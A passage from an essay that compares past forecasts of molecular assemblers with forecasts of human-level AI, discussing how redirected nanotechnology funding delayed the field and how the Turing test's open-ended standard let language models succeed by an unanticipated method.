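The timing limits how much the redirection can explain. It can't account for Smalley's own date of 2000, and it had little time to affect Birge's 2005. For the later dates, we can use a check that Armstrong and Sotala suggest for forecasting models and imagine that history had gone slightly differently. If the US government had spent $150 million of the initiative's money on positional assembly over ten years, the sum Jones later said would significantly grow the field, someone might have turned the microscope around, as CBN did, a decade or more sooner. But CBN's results are still a long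 way from an assembler, so getting them by 2010 wouldn't have made Hall's forecast correct, and probably not Drexler's. The redirection of funding is well documented and probably delayed the field by some years, but the claim that it prevented an assembler is conjecture.

### A goal that allowed any method

The Turing test sets a standard for behaviour but not for method, so a machine can pass by copying the brain, following rules or predicting the next word of a text. The definition of a molecular assembler specifies much of the method as well as the result, because an assembler has to build by positioning reactive molecules.

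That freedom mattered because few forecasters anticipated the method that worked, but they could still be right about the date. AI Impacts notes that a strong majority of AGI-09 respondents expected "integrative designs", which combine several approaches, to contribute more to human-level AI than narrow technical ones. Kurzweil expected engineers to learn from detailed scans of the brain. Turing came closer when he proposed a machine that learns, though he imagined a teacher giving it lessons and orders. The language models that passed learned mostly by predicting text that people had written for other purposes.

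This explanation has better support than most of the others, because anyone can compare the definitions and the published expectations with what happened. How much the open method mattered is still uncertain. Assembler researchers also have several possible routes, including proteins, DNA and scanning probes, and none has succeeded. But the definition of an assembler rules out many shortcuts. For example, if chemists learned to grow a flawless gram of some complicated solid by self-assembly, that wouldn't make any of the assembler dates in the table correct.
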